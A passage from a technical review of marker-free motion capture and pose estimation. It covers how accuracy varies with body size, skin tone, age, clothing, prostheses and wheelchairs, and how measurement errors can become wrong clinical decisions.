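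*Influence of Sex and Body Size on the Validity of the Microsoft Kinect* (Neufeld, Nwaokoro and Pamukoff, 2025) reports the clearest difference. Its 40 participants were physically active adults, mostly in their early twenties. Half had a BMI between 18.5 and 24.9 and half had a BMI above 30, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. Each person dropped off a 30 cm box, landed on both feet and jumped straight up while a Kinect depth camera and a marker-based system recorded the landing. Clinicians use this exercise to look for knees that collapse inward, a pattern associated with knee ligament injuries.

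One measure was the distance between the knees divided by the distance between the ankles. A value of 1 means the knees are directly above the ankles, and a lower value means they have moved inward. The table gives the averages at the moment the feet touched the ground.

| | Marker-based system | Kinect |
|---|---|---|
| BMI 18.5 to 24.9 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| BMI above 30 | 0.79 | 1.03 |

Compared with the markers, the Kinect overestimated the distance between everyone's knees, by 0.14 for the smaller people and 0.23 for the larger ones. As a result, the larger people's knees appeared further apart than the smaller people's in the Kinect data, although they were closer together according to the markers.

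The knee angle in the front view showed a similar pattern. According to the markers, the larger people's knees bent inward 6.3 degrees more than the smaller people's. The Kinect showed no significant difference, because in the larger group only, it measured about 5 degrees less than the markers did. (The paper's table of averages implies a gap of nearly 8 degrees, possibly because the two systems use opposite signs.) Sex made no difference to how well the systems agreed.

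The Kinect also failed more often on men in the larger group, who needed 13 jumps on average to produce five usable recordings, whereas the other three groups needed 8 or 9. The researchers discarded the failed recordings, so their accuracy figures cover only the jumps that the software tracked.

These results do not carry over directly to current video systems. The Kinect locates joints from the shape of the body's surface in a depth image, an older technique than today's pose estimation, and it measured the knee angle poorly in most groups. The larger people also bent their knees less on landing, to a maximum of 73 degrees compared with 88, so part of the difference may come from how they moved. Some of the disagreement may also come from timing, because each system detected the moment of contact separately.

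*The Influence of Motion Capture Method, Sex, and Body Mass Index* (Wills, 2024) compared marker-free and marker-based capture during walking, chair rises and drop jumps. The difference between the methods at the hip and knee varied with participants' characteristics in the chair rises and jumps, which both involve deep hip bending. Marker-free measurements were more repeatable from day to day than marker-based ones in every task, but less so when the hips bent deeply.

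The position of the hip joint probably contributes to this. When someone sits or squats, the thigh and abdomen close over the front of the hip, and the knees may hide it from a camera in front. Neufeld and colleagues cite earlier research in which the Kinect's and the markers' hip positions differed by more than 100 mm when the knees were deeply bent. A larger abdomen or thigh would hide the joint sooner. If so, a system that works equally well for everyone during walking could be less accurate for larger people getting up from a chair or lifting a box off the floor.

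### Markers on larger bodies

Wills takes the results as a sign that marker-free capture may be uniquely sensitive to sex and body size. But when the difference between two methods changes with body size, either method could be the cause, and there are good reasons to suspect the markers too.

Markers on the skin slide further relative to the bone when the tissue between them is thicker. Neufeld and colleagues note that this soft-tissue artefact is greater in people with a high BMI, particularly around the pelvis and thigh. They fixed the markers to rigid plates to reduce it, but still expected more error in the high-BMI group. Thicker tissue also makes it harder for an operator to feel the bony points used to place the markers.

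Some of the formulas add a further error. In this study, the software placed the hip joint a quarter of the way along the line between two markers, one on the outer side of each hip. If a person has 4 cm more tissue than average under each marker, the line is 8 cm longer and the estimated hip joint moves outward by 2 cm, although the bone has not moved. For a 40 cm thigh, this shift tilts the estimated thigh by arctan(2/40), or about 2.9 degrees, and makes the knee appear to collapse inward by the same angle.

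The larger people's knees seemed to bend 6.3 degrees further inward, and in this example the formula alone would account for almost half of that difference. The Kinect may therefore have missed a real difference, or the markers may have exaggerated one. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that larger people may need marker-based capture to avoid misjudging their injury risk. The marker measurements probably contain errors, so that advice is hard to justify without comparing them with measurements of the bones themselves.

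### Three studies that found no effect of BMI or weight

Three other studies found that errors did not depend on BMI or weight. Each has weaknesses that could have hidden an effect.

The largest study is by Pratapneni, Halvorson and colleagues (2026), *Validating Single-Camera Pose Estimation Against Multi-Camera Motion Capture for Accessible Biomechanical Assessment*. They used one smartphone to film 51 adults, some with chronic low back pain, walking on a treadmill, standing up from a chair, and bending their trunks forward and back. The program MeTRAbs estimated their 3D joint positions. Participants' BMI ranged from 18.0 to 40.1, and the researchers found no significant relationship between BMI and the error in any joint's position. They describe the method as robust to differences in body build.

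However, the reference was Theia3D with eight cameras, which is itself marker-free. Both systems use neural networks to find the body in the images, so they may make similar mistakes on the same people, which would make the measured error too small. Pratapneni and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their study tested whether one camera measures larger bodies about as well as eight cameras do.

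The sample also contained few large people, with an average BMI of 25.8 (standard deviation 4.6). If BMI followed a bell curve, about nine of the 51 people would have a BMI above 30 and only one or two above 35. In a group of 51, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. The strongest correlation between BMI and position error was 0.26, for the right ankle during trunk bending, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

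The researchers also rescaled each recording to fit the Theia3D skeleton as closely as possible before they measured position errors. If the software had overestimated heavier people's size by 5%, this step would have removed that error. Rescaling does not change joint angles, but the researchers compared BMI only with position errors. It is therefore unknown whether the joint-angle errors, which averaged from about 2 to 11 degrees, grew with body size.

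In *Validity of Markerless Motion Capture System and Its Correlation with Physical Characteristics* (2025), Bak, Ahn and colleagues tested a five-camera system based on OpenPose. Eleven healthy young adults stood and moved one leg forward, backward, outward and inward as far as they could. The error in the hip's range of movement averaged about 6 degrees, and its correlation with BMI was only 0.11. However, only three participants had a BMI above 25 and none reached 30, so the study cannot show how the system performs in people with obesity.

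The third study, *A Deep Learning Model for Markerless Pose Estimation Based on Keypoint Augmentation* (Ruescas-Nicolau, Medina-Ripoll and colleagues, 2024), used computer-generated images of real people. A scanner recorded the moving body surface of 71 adults as they walked, ran, squatted and jumped. The researchers rendered each scan from 48 viewpoints, ran MediaPipe on the images and triangulated the keypoints. They then trained three networks to convert the keypoints into anatomical landmarks, much as OpenCap's marker enhancer does. In tests on 14 people whose scans were not used in training, height, weight and sex had no significant effect on the errors in landmark positions or joint angles. The best network's joint angles were wrong by 3.6 degrees on average.

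All three networks received each person's height, weight and sex as inputs, so they could learn to correct for them. Ruescas-Nicolau and colleagues think this is why the characteristics made no difference to the remaining error. The result is encouraging for systems that use this information, but provides little evidence about systems that don't.

The study's reference landmarks were also points on the scanned skin. In a larger person, the skin over the pelvis lies further from the bone, and comparing two sets of surface points cannot detect that distance. The 14 test participants weighed 67 kg on average. Only seven were women, and they averaged 56 kg, compared with 71 kg for the women in the training group. The test therefore included few heavy women, if any.

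Body size probably matters in at least some systems and movements, but none of this research gives a reliable estimate of how many degrees to add to the expected error for a larger person. The results also come mainly from young adults, with an average age of about 21 in the Kinect study, 24 in the hip study and 33 in the tests with scanned bodies.

### Sex and height

In the hip study, the error did differ by height, averaging 7.6 degrees in the five shorter people and 4.5 degrees in the six taller ones. Bak and colleagues suggest that this is because the same keypoint error tilts a shorter body segment more.

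Geometry can explain only part of the result. The longer-legged group's legs were about 15% longer on average, so the same keypoint error should produce an angle error about 15% larger in the shorter-legged group, but the measured error was 53% larger. With so few people, chance could account for much of the rest.

The two systems also defined the hip angle differently. The video system measured the thigh against the line of the trunk, and the marker-based system measured it against a fixed direction in the laboratory. If someone leaned back by 5 degrees while lifting a leg, the two hip angles would therefore differ by about 5 degrees even if both systems tracked every joint perfectly. If the shorter participants leaned more, their errors would appear larger.

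The effects of height and sex are impossible to separate in this group because each of the four men was taller than all seven women. The error averaged 4.3 degrees for the men and 6.9 for the women. This difference was not statistically significant and could reflect leg length, body shape, posture or chance.

Sex had no effect on agreement in the study by Neufeld and colleagues or on error in the tests with scanned bodies. Only Wills reports that it may matter, in the tasks with deep hip bending. Some difference would be physically plausible. Neufeld and colleagues cite research showing that women have more soft tissue around the hips than men in the same BMI category, which could affect both camera and marker measurements.

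### Skin tone and sex in photographs

Skin tone could affect how easily a program finds a joint, especially if the training photographs show few darker-skinned people. Researchers usually test this by comparing keypoint scores between photographs grouped by skin tone.

In *A Case Study in Fairness Evaluation*, LaChance, Thong and colleagues (2023) examined the 657 COCO test images that showed one person whose sex, age and skin tone they could judge. Of these, 434 showed men and 223 showed women. Lighter-skinned people appeared in 600 images and darker-skinned people in 57, of which only 17 showed women. The researchers judged these traits from appearance, starting with software's guesses and correcting about 22% of them for sex and 31% for age.

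The researchers then tested three programs from 2022 or earlier. The table gives each program's average precision, a score out of 100 based on the keypoint similarity measure described earlier.

| Group | Images | OpenPose | MoveNet | PoseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned | 600 | 79.3 | 77.1 | 56.8 |
| Darker-skinned | 57 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 47.0 |
| Men | 434 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 55.3 |
| Women | 223 | 78.2 | 75.9 | 57.1 |
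| Aged 18 or under | 116 | 80.3 | 80.4 | 59.1 |
| Aged 19 to 30 | 261 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 51.5 |
| Aged 31 to 50 | 224 | 78.2 | 75.3 | 59.1 |
| Aged 51 or over | 56 | 78.2 | 79.6 | 61.4 |

OpenPose's and MoveNet's scores for lighter- and darker-skinned people differed by less than one point, with one program scoring higher for lighter skin and the other for darker skin. PoseNet, by far the least accurate program overall, scored almost ten points lower for darker-skinned people. Scores for men and women differed by about two points, with OpenPose and MoveNet scoring higher for one sex and PoseNet for the other.

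To check how stable the results were, LaChance and colleagues repeatedly drew 57 images at random from the 600 of lighter-skinned people and compared each draw with the 57 of darker-skinned people. For OpenPose and MoveNet, the direction of the difference depended on which images they drew. Each photograph makes up almost 2% of a group of 57, so a few people in awkward poses can change the result more than any effect of skin tone. The result does not rule out a small disadvantage or a small advantage for darker-skinned people.

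### A more diverse set of photographs

A newer benchmark largely solves the problem of small groups. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, which has 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and territories. The participants agreed to this use of their photographs, were paid for them, and reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. About 45% of the images come from Africa, compared with an estimated 3% of COCO's.

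The supplement to the FHIBE paper gives results for PoseResNet, HRNet and ViTPose, three pose estimation networks trained on COCO. In each of six skin tone categories, all three networks placed 98% or 99% of keypoints close enough to the annotators' marks. The share was also 98% or 99% for people who use "she" and for people who use "he". Training mainly on photographs of lighter-skinned people therefore did not produce a visible gap between skin tones at this level of precision.

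Scores were lowest for people with Oceanian ancestry, at 0.93 to 0.98 depending on the network. Scores for every other region were 0.98 or 0.99. But only 96 images show people with Oceanian ancestry, compared with more than 5,000 for African ancestry, and each participant contributed several images. A few people or difficult poses could explain the lower scores.

The main paper also reports that, across eight computer-vision tasks, models more often performed worst on older people, people with darker skin and people with African ancestry. Most of the largest gaps occurred in finding or analysing faces, and pose estimation was among the tasks with the smallest gaps, so the overall pattern may not apply to motion capture.

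The pose estimation test supplied a correct box around each person, so it did not measure how well software finds people in an image. FHIBE tests that separately. One widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, scored 0.92 for the darkest skin category and 0.88 for the lightest. In another collection of photographs, scores were slightly higher for lighter skin.

Xiang and colleagues traced much of this to how much of the body was visible. When they compared only images in which most keypoints were visible, the detector's performance no longer differed significantly by skin tone. The detector's typical score differed by at most 10% between skin tones, but it was 30% lower in pictures of two people hugging than in pictures of one person alone. In rehabilitation, overlap between therapist and patient may therefore be a greater practical problem than skin tone.

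FHIBE is an easier test than many real recordings. Its subjects tend to be close to the camera, near the centre of the picture and fully visible, and the networks score so highly that the scores can differ only slightly between groups. Recordings from a dim corridor or a crowded factory could show differences that these photographs do not. The researchers collected height, weight and pregnancy status but withheld the individual labels for privacy, so outside developers cannot compare pose estimation scores by body size or pregnancy.

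### Why a keypoint score does not give an error in degrees

Groups that all score 0.99 can still differ in accuracy, because the test counts a keypoint as correct if it lies within half the length of the head segment of its true position. For a person with a 20 cm head segment, that allows an error of 10 cm. A 10 cm error in the hip keypoint, at right angles to a 40 cm thigh, tilts the estimated thigh by 14 degrees.

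Two groups can therefore have the same score but very different joint-angle errors. Suppose the hip keypoint is typically off by 1 cm in one group and 8 cm in the other, again at right angles to the thigh. Every keypoint counts as correct, yet the thigh angle is wrong by 1.4 degrees in the first group and 11.3 degrees in the second.

The score also combines body points that are easy to find with ones that are hard to find. Networks trained on COCO locate the nose, eyes and ears as well as the hips and knees, so good results on the face can hide poor results at the hip. If annotators misplace the hip more on larger or more heavily clothed people, the score would not show that either.

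Researchers cannot convert PoseNet's ten-point gap between lighter and darker skin into a difference in knee-angle accuracy, because the gap could come from a few photographs in which the program mistook one leg for the other, or from many small errors that barely affect the angle. To measure the effect on joint angles, they would have to film people with different skin tones performing the same movements in the same light, and compare the angles with a reference measurement. Markers would be a better reference here than in studies of body size, because skin tone does not affect how far they slide over the bone.

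### Children and older adults

The photograph scores show no consistent drop at either end of the age range. In the COCO images, all three programs scored about the same or higher for people aged 18 or under compared with those aged 19 to 30. For people over 50, PoseNet and MoveNet scored higher than for the 19 to 30 group, but OpenPose scored about two points lower. In FHIBE, people aged 60 or over had scores of 0.99 to 1.00, slightly above those of the youngest adults, but the dataset contains no children and its oldest participants were 75.

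Joint angles in children could still be less accurate. If the keypoint error is as large in centimetres for children as for adults, the 3 cm error that tilts a 40 cm thigh by 4.3 degrees would tilt a young child's 25 cm thigh by 6.8 degrees. If the error shrinks in proportion to the body, the child's angle is as accurate as the adult's. The COCO score can't be used to tell which case applies, because its tolerance is adjusted to the person's size in the image.

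Body proportions may also affect errors. Young children have larger heads and shorter legs for their height than adults, so a skeleton model with adult proportions fits them less well. The training data for OpenCap's marker enhancer includes shrunken skeletons, but these help little with young children because a 1.70 m adult scaled to 90% is still 1.53 m tall, far taller than a six-year-old.

The Theia3D results in the previous section do not show whether errors depend on age. The children in that comparison mainly had cerebral palsy and the adults were healthy, so any difference in error could come from age, size or the way the children walked. Age is also hard to isolate in older adults, who are more likely to walk slowly, stoop or have a painful joint. A fair test of age would compare healthy people of different ages performing the same movement at a similar speed.

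Pratapneni and colleagues recruited an older group than most studies, with an average age of 51.5 years and a wide spread of ages. They found no significant difference in position error between people with and without low back pain, but did not report whether the error changed with age.

### Clothing and pregnancy

Clothing could affect the measurements more directly than age or skin tone because it covers the joints. Close-fitting trousers still show where the knee bends, but under a long skirt, robe or protective coverall, the network has to estimate the knee's position from the fabric and the visible parts of the body. Loose fabric can also keep swinging after the leg stops, which could shift the estimated joint position just when a clinician wants to measure the joint's largest angle.

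Bak and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that clothing on the arms and legs can interfere with how marker-free systems locate joint centres. Many accuracy figures come from people dressed to avoid this problem. For example, Ruescas-Nicolau and colleagues had participants wear tight garments and remove anything that hid or distorted their body shape. The errors of about 4 degrees in that study therefore reflect favourable conditions, and accuracy may be lower in clinics that film patients in their own clothes.

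Systems trained on everyday photographs may cope well with loose clothing, because those photographs include people in coats, dresses and loose trousers. Networks trained only on laboratory video have few such examples, since most people in those videos wear shorts and have bare legs. But even when a network always places the knee somewhere plausible under a skirt, the position can still be wrong, because the people who labelled the training images had to guess where the knee was.

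A direct test would film the same people in tight and loose clothing. People never repeat a movement exactly, so researchers would also need to measure how much joint angles vary between repetitions in the same clothes. A difference of 3 degrees between outfits means little if two walks in the same shorts differ by as much. Markers are hard to use as a reference here because loose fabric hides them from the infrared cameras or pushes them against the skin.

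How religious dress and protective workwear affect errors would depend on the garment. A full-length robe hides the hips and knees, which a headscarf leaves visible. A padded jacket changes the apparent width of the shoulders and trunk, while a close-fitting harness may leave the body's outline clear. FHIBE's annotations of full-body clothing, headwear and gloves in each picture could help researchers look for such effects. The published table of pose estimation scores covers pronouns, skin tone, age and ancestry, but not clothing.

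Pregnancy changes the body's shape and how it moves. A larger abdomen can hide the front of the pelvis, particularly when the person sits or bends forward, and a skeleton model based on average proportions may place the trunk incorrectly. Many pregnant people also lean back slightly as the abdomen grows. A system designed around typical posture could record this as a bend at the hip or lower back, or estimate the trunk as more upright than it is. BMI is a poor substitute for testing these effects because the extra weight is concentrated at the front of the body, close to the points that define the pelvis.

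## What happens with missing limbs, prostheses, wheelchairs and walking aids?

Most pose estimation programs are built to find the same set of joints in everyone. If part of a leg is missing, the program usually marks a knee and an ankle anyway, and if the person wears a prosthesis, the program may put those joints in the wrong place or fail to detect them. In one test of two prosthesis users, a standard program's joint angles were off by 10 and 30 degrees on the prosthetic leg, compared with 3 and 6 degrees on the other leg. Retraining the program helps, but researchers have mostly tried this on very few people. Studies of wheelchairs and walking aids have mainly covered keypoints and step detection, so the errors in joint angles are largely unknown.

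### A fixed list of joints

The standard COCO list has 17 keypoints, including both elbows, wrists, knees and ankles. A network trained on it estimates a position and a confidence value for every keypoint. A low confidence value is the only way its output can show that a wrist is missing. The list also has no keypoint for the end of a residual limb, the part of an arm or leg that a person has after an amputation or from birth.

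Du, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *InclusiveVidPose* that ViTPose, a network trained on COCO, marked a natural ankle on a prosthesis and placed a missing wrist on the person's torso. When one thigh was much shorter than the other, it put the knee halfway between the hip and the ankle. If the hip, knee and ankle points lie on a straight line, the calculated knee angle is zero, however far the knee is bent.

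3D methods have the same problem. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Prosthesis-Aware 3D Human Pose Estimation*, explain that lifting networks, which convert 2D keypoints to 3D, carry over the misplaced keypoints and are designed for a complete set of joints. Body-mesh models learn their shapes from people without amputations, so they cannot represent a prosthesis such as a running blade, which is a curved spring with no ankle.

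### Residual limbs

Du and colleagues collected 313 videos of 398 people with amputations, limb differences from birth or prosthetic limbs, taken from YouTube and the archives of the International Paralympic Committee. About half wore a prosthesis. The researchers added eight keypoints to the COCO list for left or right residual limbs that end above or below the elbow or knee. They used video because a hidden forearm can look identical to a missing one in a single photograph, but usually comes into view when the person moves.

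Training on these videos raised the score of the largest version of ViTPose from 81.5 to 86.7 out of 100 on the standard 17 keypoints. Even the score before training was higher than the 78.8 that the network achieves on COCO's own photographs. However, the score ignores joints that do not exist, so a program loses no points for marking a forearm that isn't there, and a high score does not show that it copes well with missing limbs.

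Du and colleagues therefore added a second measure. For each real keypoint, it checks whether the network assigns higher confidence to that point than to any point that cannot exist alongside it, such as a wrist on an arm that ends above the elbow. Even after training on the new videos, the networks passed this check for only 54 to 74% of keypoints.

The retrained ViTPose located the ends of residual limbs almost as well as ordinary joints, with a score of 84.2. After the same training, two networks that combine neighbouring video frames scored about 70 to 82 on the joints from the shoulders to the ankles, but only 12 to 17 on the ends of residual legs and below 2 on the ends of residual arms. Du and colleagues think that these networks treat a missing limb as a temporarily hidden one. Once the network has placed the end of the limb where a wrist or ankle would normally be, smoothing over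 time keeps it there. The resulting motion is steady and looks plausible, so an operator could easily miss the error.

These are keypoint scores, not errors in degrees. A 3 cm keypoint error at right angles to the thigh would tilt the estimated position of a 20 cm residual thigh by 8.5 degrees, about twice as much as for a 40 cm thigh.

### Prosthetic legs

For *ProGait*, Yin, Yang and colleagues filmed four people with above-knee amputations trying out newly fitted prosthetic legs. The 412 clips show them from the front and side, either between parallel bars or in a hallway with a staff member beside them. The table gives keypoint scores, out of 100, for three networks trained on general photographs and for one of them, RTMPose, after retraining on ProGait.

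| Network | Body and feet | Knees, ankles and feet only |
|---|---|---|
| HRNet | 75.0 | 62.5 |
| ViPNAS | 76.1 | 63.1 |
| RTMPose | 85.5 | 80.4 |
| RTMPose, retrained | 94.7 | 91.8 |

All three general networks scored lower on the legs than on the body as a whole. The leg score covers both the natural and the prosthetic leg, so the networks probably did worse on the prosthetic leg than this score indicates. The reported gain from retraining may be slightly too large, because most of the reference keypoints came from a related network, RTMW, which the researchers had trained on the same project's videos. They checked its output and corrected the remaining errors by hand.

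Yin and colleagues used about 10% of the data for testing and kept the people in the test set out of the training set. The two people with the fewest clips together account for 31% of the data, so the test probably covered only one person. It shows that training a network on some prosthesis users can improve its tracking of a new one, but not how much the improvement varies between people or whether it extends to below-knee prostheses or people with two prosthetic legs. Filming the same four people more often would not answer those questions, although it could show how the type of prosthetic knee affects tracking.

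The researchers also trained a network to sort the clips into nine types of gait from the keypoints. It was right about 80% of the time with side views alone, but only 37% with the whole dataset. They divided the clips into five groups and tested the network on each in turn. Because the clips showed only four people, at least one person must have appeared in more than one group, so some of the tests used people who were also in the training data.

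A larger clinical study suggests that tracking depends on the level of amputation. In *Validation of portable in-clinic video-based gait analysis for prosthesis users*, Cimorelli, Patel and colleagues (2024) filmed 19 people with a smartphone during ordinary appointments. A network trained on COCO often tracked prostheses adequately, but its ankle tracking was worse for people with two prosthetic legs or higher amputations. It was particularly poor for one person with two above-knee prostheses and another with an amputation at the hip.

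### Errors in joint angles

Zhou, Iskandar and Chiam (2025), in *Diffusion models enable zero-shot pose estimation for lower-limb prosthetic users*, tried to avoid retraining by changing the images. For each video frame, software traced the outlines, an image generator used them to draw an able-bodied person in the same pose, and OpenPose searched the new picture for keypoints. The researchers tested this on YouTube videos of a woman with an above-knee amputation and a man with a below-knee amputation. The table gives the average joint-angle error in degrees.

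| Person and leg | Original video | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Above-knee amputation, prosthetic leg | 29.6 | 6.7 |
| Above-knee amputation, intact leg | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Below-knee amputation, prosthetic leg | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Below-knee amputation, intact leg | 2.9 | 3.3 |

The error on the prosthetic side fell sharply in both people. The generated images preserved some of the abnormal movement, such as a difference in timing between the woman's two legs. But her ankle curve did not improve, and the method confused left and right more often than OpenPose did on the original video. Processing took 8 to 10 seconds per frame, so a ten-second walk would take more than half an hour.

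The reference was another network trained on a small number of hand-labelled frames, not a marker-based system. On one set of the man's videos, the reference network's joint angles differed from hand labelling by 1.6 degrees on average. This is accurate enough to confirm the large improvements, but two people are too few to estimate a typical error for prosthesis users.

Commercial software can make similar mistakes without any obvious sign of failure. *Gait assessment using a 2D video-based motion analysis app in healthy subjects* (Doerks, Harms and colleagues, 2025) compared the Orthelligent VISION app with a marker-based system in ten healthy young adults. The app analyses a 30-second video from a tablet, and its intended uses include the care of people with prostheses and braces. The two systems' measurements of how far each joint moved during a stride differed on average by 3.7 degrees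 at the hip, 3.8 at the knee and 5.4 at the ankle. Individual results varied much more, with limits of agreement up to 20 degrees apart at the ankle.

The researchers also tested one person with a below-knee prosthesis and one with an above-knee prosthesis. They published joint-angle curves for both but no error figures, so readers cannot compare the two groups' average errors. In both people, the app showed the prosthetic foot pointing downward as it pushed off the ground. In the person with the above-knee prosthesis, it also showed the knee bending by up to 20 degrees while the leg carried weight. Doerks and colleagues say the prostheses made these movements impossible, and the marker-based system measured far less of them.

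Both movements are normal in able-bodied walking. The app may therefore have replaced the prosthesis's movement with a typical one, a risk that Delaplace and colleagues raised about networks trained on able-bodied people. The app also measured a smaller difference between the two legs than the marker-based system did, so a prosthetist who relied on it could conclude that a patient walks more evenly than they do. Doerks and colleagues cite a similar finding for Theia3D in people with below-knee amputations, so the problem is not limited to cheap single-camera systems.

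### Wheelchairs

A wheelchair hides parts of the legs and hips and adds parts that a network can mistake for limbs. In examples from *WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024), the widely used program Detectron2 placed one person's shin on a wheel, another's shins on a hand and a third's legs on the upper body, and failed to detect a wheelchair dancer at all. The researchers blame the training data, citing a survey of 704 open datasets of human movement that found none showing people with disabilities playing sport or doing everyday tasks.

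Researchers used a game engine to create images of people in wheelchairs, 70,000 for each version of the dataset. They took movements from a general motion-capture collection and from software that generates movement from text, then fixed the legs to the chair and randomly rotated the leg joints by up to 10 degrees. After training on these images, existing programs found real wheelchair users and their keypoints more accurately.

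The method represents all wheelchair users with four limbs, although some have had amputations. Random leg movement is unlikely to reproduce a spasm. The general recordings may include few people who slump because their trunk muscles are weak. A network trained on these images could therefore become better at recognising a seated person without learning the ways many wheelchair users move.

*SAFER-Activities* (Lamsal, Wickramatilake and colleagues, 2026) provides real images for testing. Its 6,846 images contain 8,324 hand-labelled human figures, seen from several directions and often with much of the body hidden. The team has not yet used them to retrain a network. Participants in the wider project were aged 18 to 58, so the images do not represent older wheelchair users.

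Both projects focus on keypoint positions. The shoulder angle may matter more to a therapist, because years of pushing a wheelchair can damage the shoulder.

### Walking aids and helpers

Cimorelli and colleagues found that canes and crutches occasionally made their software detect steps that had not happened. The software was trained to recognise steps from the movement of the whole body, and some people using an aid moved their arms in a less common pattern. The researchers retrained it without the elbows and wrists. This is reasonable for counting steps, but it would not help a clinician who wants to know how a patient's arms move with crutches. The study reports no separate error for people who used an aid.

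Someone helping the patient can cause a different error. In some recordings, the network marked a nearby therapist's joint instead of the patient's corresponding prosthetic joint. The researchers had already identified the patient by hand, so selecting the right person does not prevent this error if someone else's leg is close enough.

When staff blocked the side view of the patient in the ProGait hallway recordings, Yin and colleagues kept only one direction of the walk, so their scores may be better than a clinic would get from unselected video. HRNet's leg score was higher between parallel bars than in the hallway (69 compared with 54), but RTMPose's was lower (76 compared with 81), so the results do not show whether the bars or a helper cause more trouble.

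None of these studies measured how a walking frame or leg brace affects joint angles. A frame's tubes can cover the shins in a front view, and a network could label a tube as a leg. A brace may stop the ankle from moving. If the software fills in typical movement, as the app appears to have done with prostheses, it could still show the ankle bending. Researchers could test this by comparing the reported angle with the range the brace allows.

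### Remedies

Retraining works best when the new images resemble the patient. Cimorelli and colleagues labelled 20 frames from each person whose prosthesis the standard network tracked badly, then retrained the network on those frames. It tracked the prostheses much better, but they tested it only on these same people. A clinic would have to repeat the labelling for each new patient, and perhaps again when the patient changes prosthesis.

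Training for one group can also make a program worse for others. When Du and colleagues trained networks on their own videos and COCO together, the largest ViTPose scored 79.1 on COCO, compared with 78.8 before. A much smaller network, YOLOX-Pose-T, fell from 52.6 to 41.7. They attribute such losses to the extra keypoints, which leave less of the network's capacity for the standard ones. Losses in small networks could matter for software that has to run on a phone.

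Extra keypoints are useful only if they match the purpose of the measurement. Du and colleagues mark the end of the residual limb but not the prosthesis. Their keypoints can therefore show how a residual thigh swings, but not how far a prosthetic knee bends, which a prosthetist needs to know to adjust the knee. Yin and colleagues place keypoints on the prosthetic knee and foot. Wen and colleagues, who recorded six people with running blades, measure the shape of the whole blade because it has no ankle to mark. A network that is accurate by one of these definitions may be wrong by another, so developers need to state which one they use.

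Software could also leave out joints that a person does not have. Du and colleagues' annotators agreed in advance which of the 25 keypoints applied to each person. Clinic staff could enter this information for each patient before recording, so that the software would not report, for example, a missing left ankle. The software would still have to find the end of the residual limb.

For joints that exist but are hard to see, the software can withhold results when its confidence is low. Cimorelli and colleagues tested this on walks recorded from the front. Excluding walks with an average confidence below 0.7 at the prosthetic ankle reduced the average error in step rate from 4.8 to 1.0 steps per minute, but the error in walking speed only from 0.14 to 0.13 metres per second. In their study, low confidence generally matched poor tracking as judged by eye, but Du and colleagues found that networks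 can also assign high confidence to joints that cannot exist.

Withholding results when ankle tracking is poor would also exclude many foot contacts. Only about 55% of those in Cimorelli and colleagues' front-view recordings came from sessions with good ankle tracking. People with high or double amputations would be the most likely to receive no result, because tracking was worst for them. The average error in the remaining recordings would then be a poor guide to how well the software works for them.

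## How does a measurement error become a wrong decision, and has anyone been harmed?

A measurement error harms someone only if it puts a person or job in the wrong category, a professional or employer acts on that category, and the action leaves somebody worse off. Many errors do not meet all three conditions. As of early December 2026, web and news searches about clinics and home rehabilitation had found no documented case of a wrong measurement from a marker-free system harming anyone. The searches did not directly query the adverse-event database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AI incident databases or court dockets, and they did not cover lawsuits over workplace systems, so they may have missed cases.

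### From the video to the consequence

A hypothetical physiotherapy clinic films people squatting on one leg and classes anyone whose knee moves inward by more than 10 degrees, an invented cut-off, as high risk. One patient's knee moves inward by 8 degrees, but the software places the hip keypoint about 3.5 cm too far outward and reports 13 degrees, so the clinic classes the patient as high risk. A physiotherapist advises against football until the knee is stronger, and the patient misses a season for no benefit.

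A measurement error can be stopped at any step before it becomes a wrong decision. The operator may notice it on the screen. Bird, Koltun and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive utility of commercial grade technologies for assessing musculoskeletal injury risk*, screened US Marine officer candidates with a marker-free system and looked for digital skeletons that visibly missed a joint. When they found one, they had the candidate repeat the movement or had the software track the recording again. A 3.5 cm error in the position of the hip would probably pass this check.

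The error may also leave the classification unchanged. If the patient's knee moved inward by only 2 degrees, the software would report 7, still below the cut-off. Even if the software flags the patient, the physiotherapist may watch the squat, examine the hip and decide that the number is wrong. And if the only advice is strengthening exercises, a patient flagged by mistake loses little more than time.

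An error in the other direction can leave someone without treatment they need. At work, it can lead an employer to leave a dangerous job unchanged, unless a safety specialist watches the job or the workers report pain.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a similar chain for medical AI in general. It notes that accurate results can also cause harm, for example when a tool refers more patients than a clinic has time to see. It also summarises research on how often clinicians catch a tool's mistakes. In a randomized study of 457 clinicians, a systematically biased AI tool reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and images explaining the tool's output did not significantly lessen this effect. In 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, reviewers found harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Of these recommendations,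 67 appeared in the final notes, so clinicians apparently kept out about 40%.

Neither study involved motion capture. A physiotherapist can see the patient move, but a difference of 5 degrees is hard to judge by eye.

### A cut-off of 10 degrees

Suppose the clinic's system has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and the errors follow a bell curve. The chance that a reading exceeds the cut-off is then

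P = Φ((true angle + bias − 10) / 3)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table gives the chance that the clinic flags a person, depending on the true angle and the bias.

| True angle | No bias | Bias of −5 degrees | Bias of +5 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 0.4% | almost 0% | 16% |
| 8 degrees | 25% | 1% | 84% |
| 12 degrees | 75% | 16% | 99% |
| 20 degrees | almost 100% | 95% | almost 100% |

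Even without bias, the clinic misses a quarter of people whose true angle is 12 degrees and wrongly flags a quarter of those at 8. A bias of minus 5 degrees makes it miss 84% of the people at 12, while a bias of plus 5 makes it wrongly flag 84% of those at 8. People far from the 10-degree cut-off mostly get the right result, so the harm a given error can do depends on how many people are near it.

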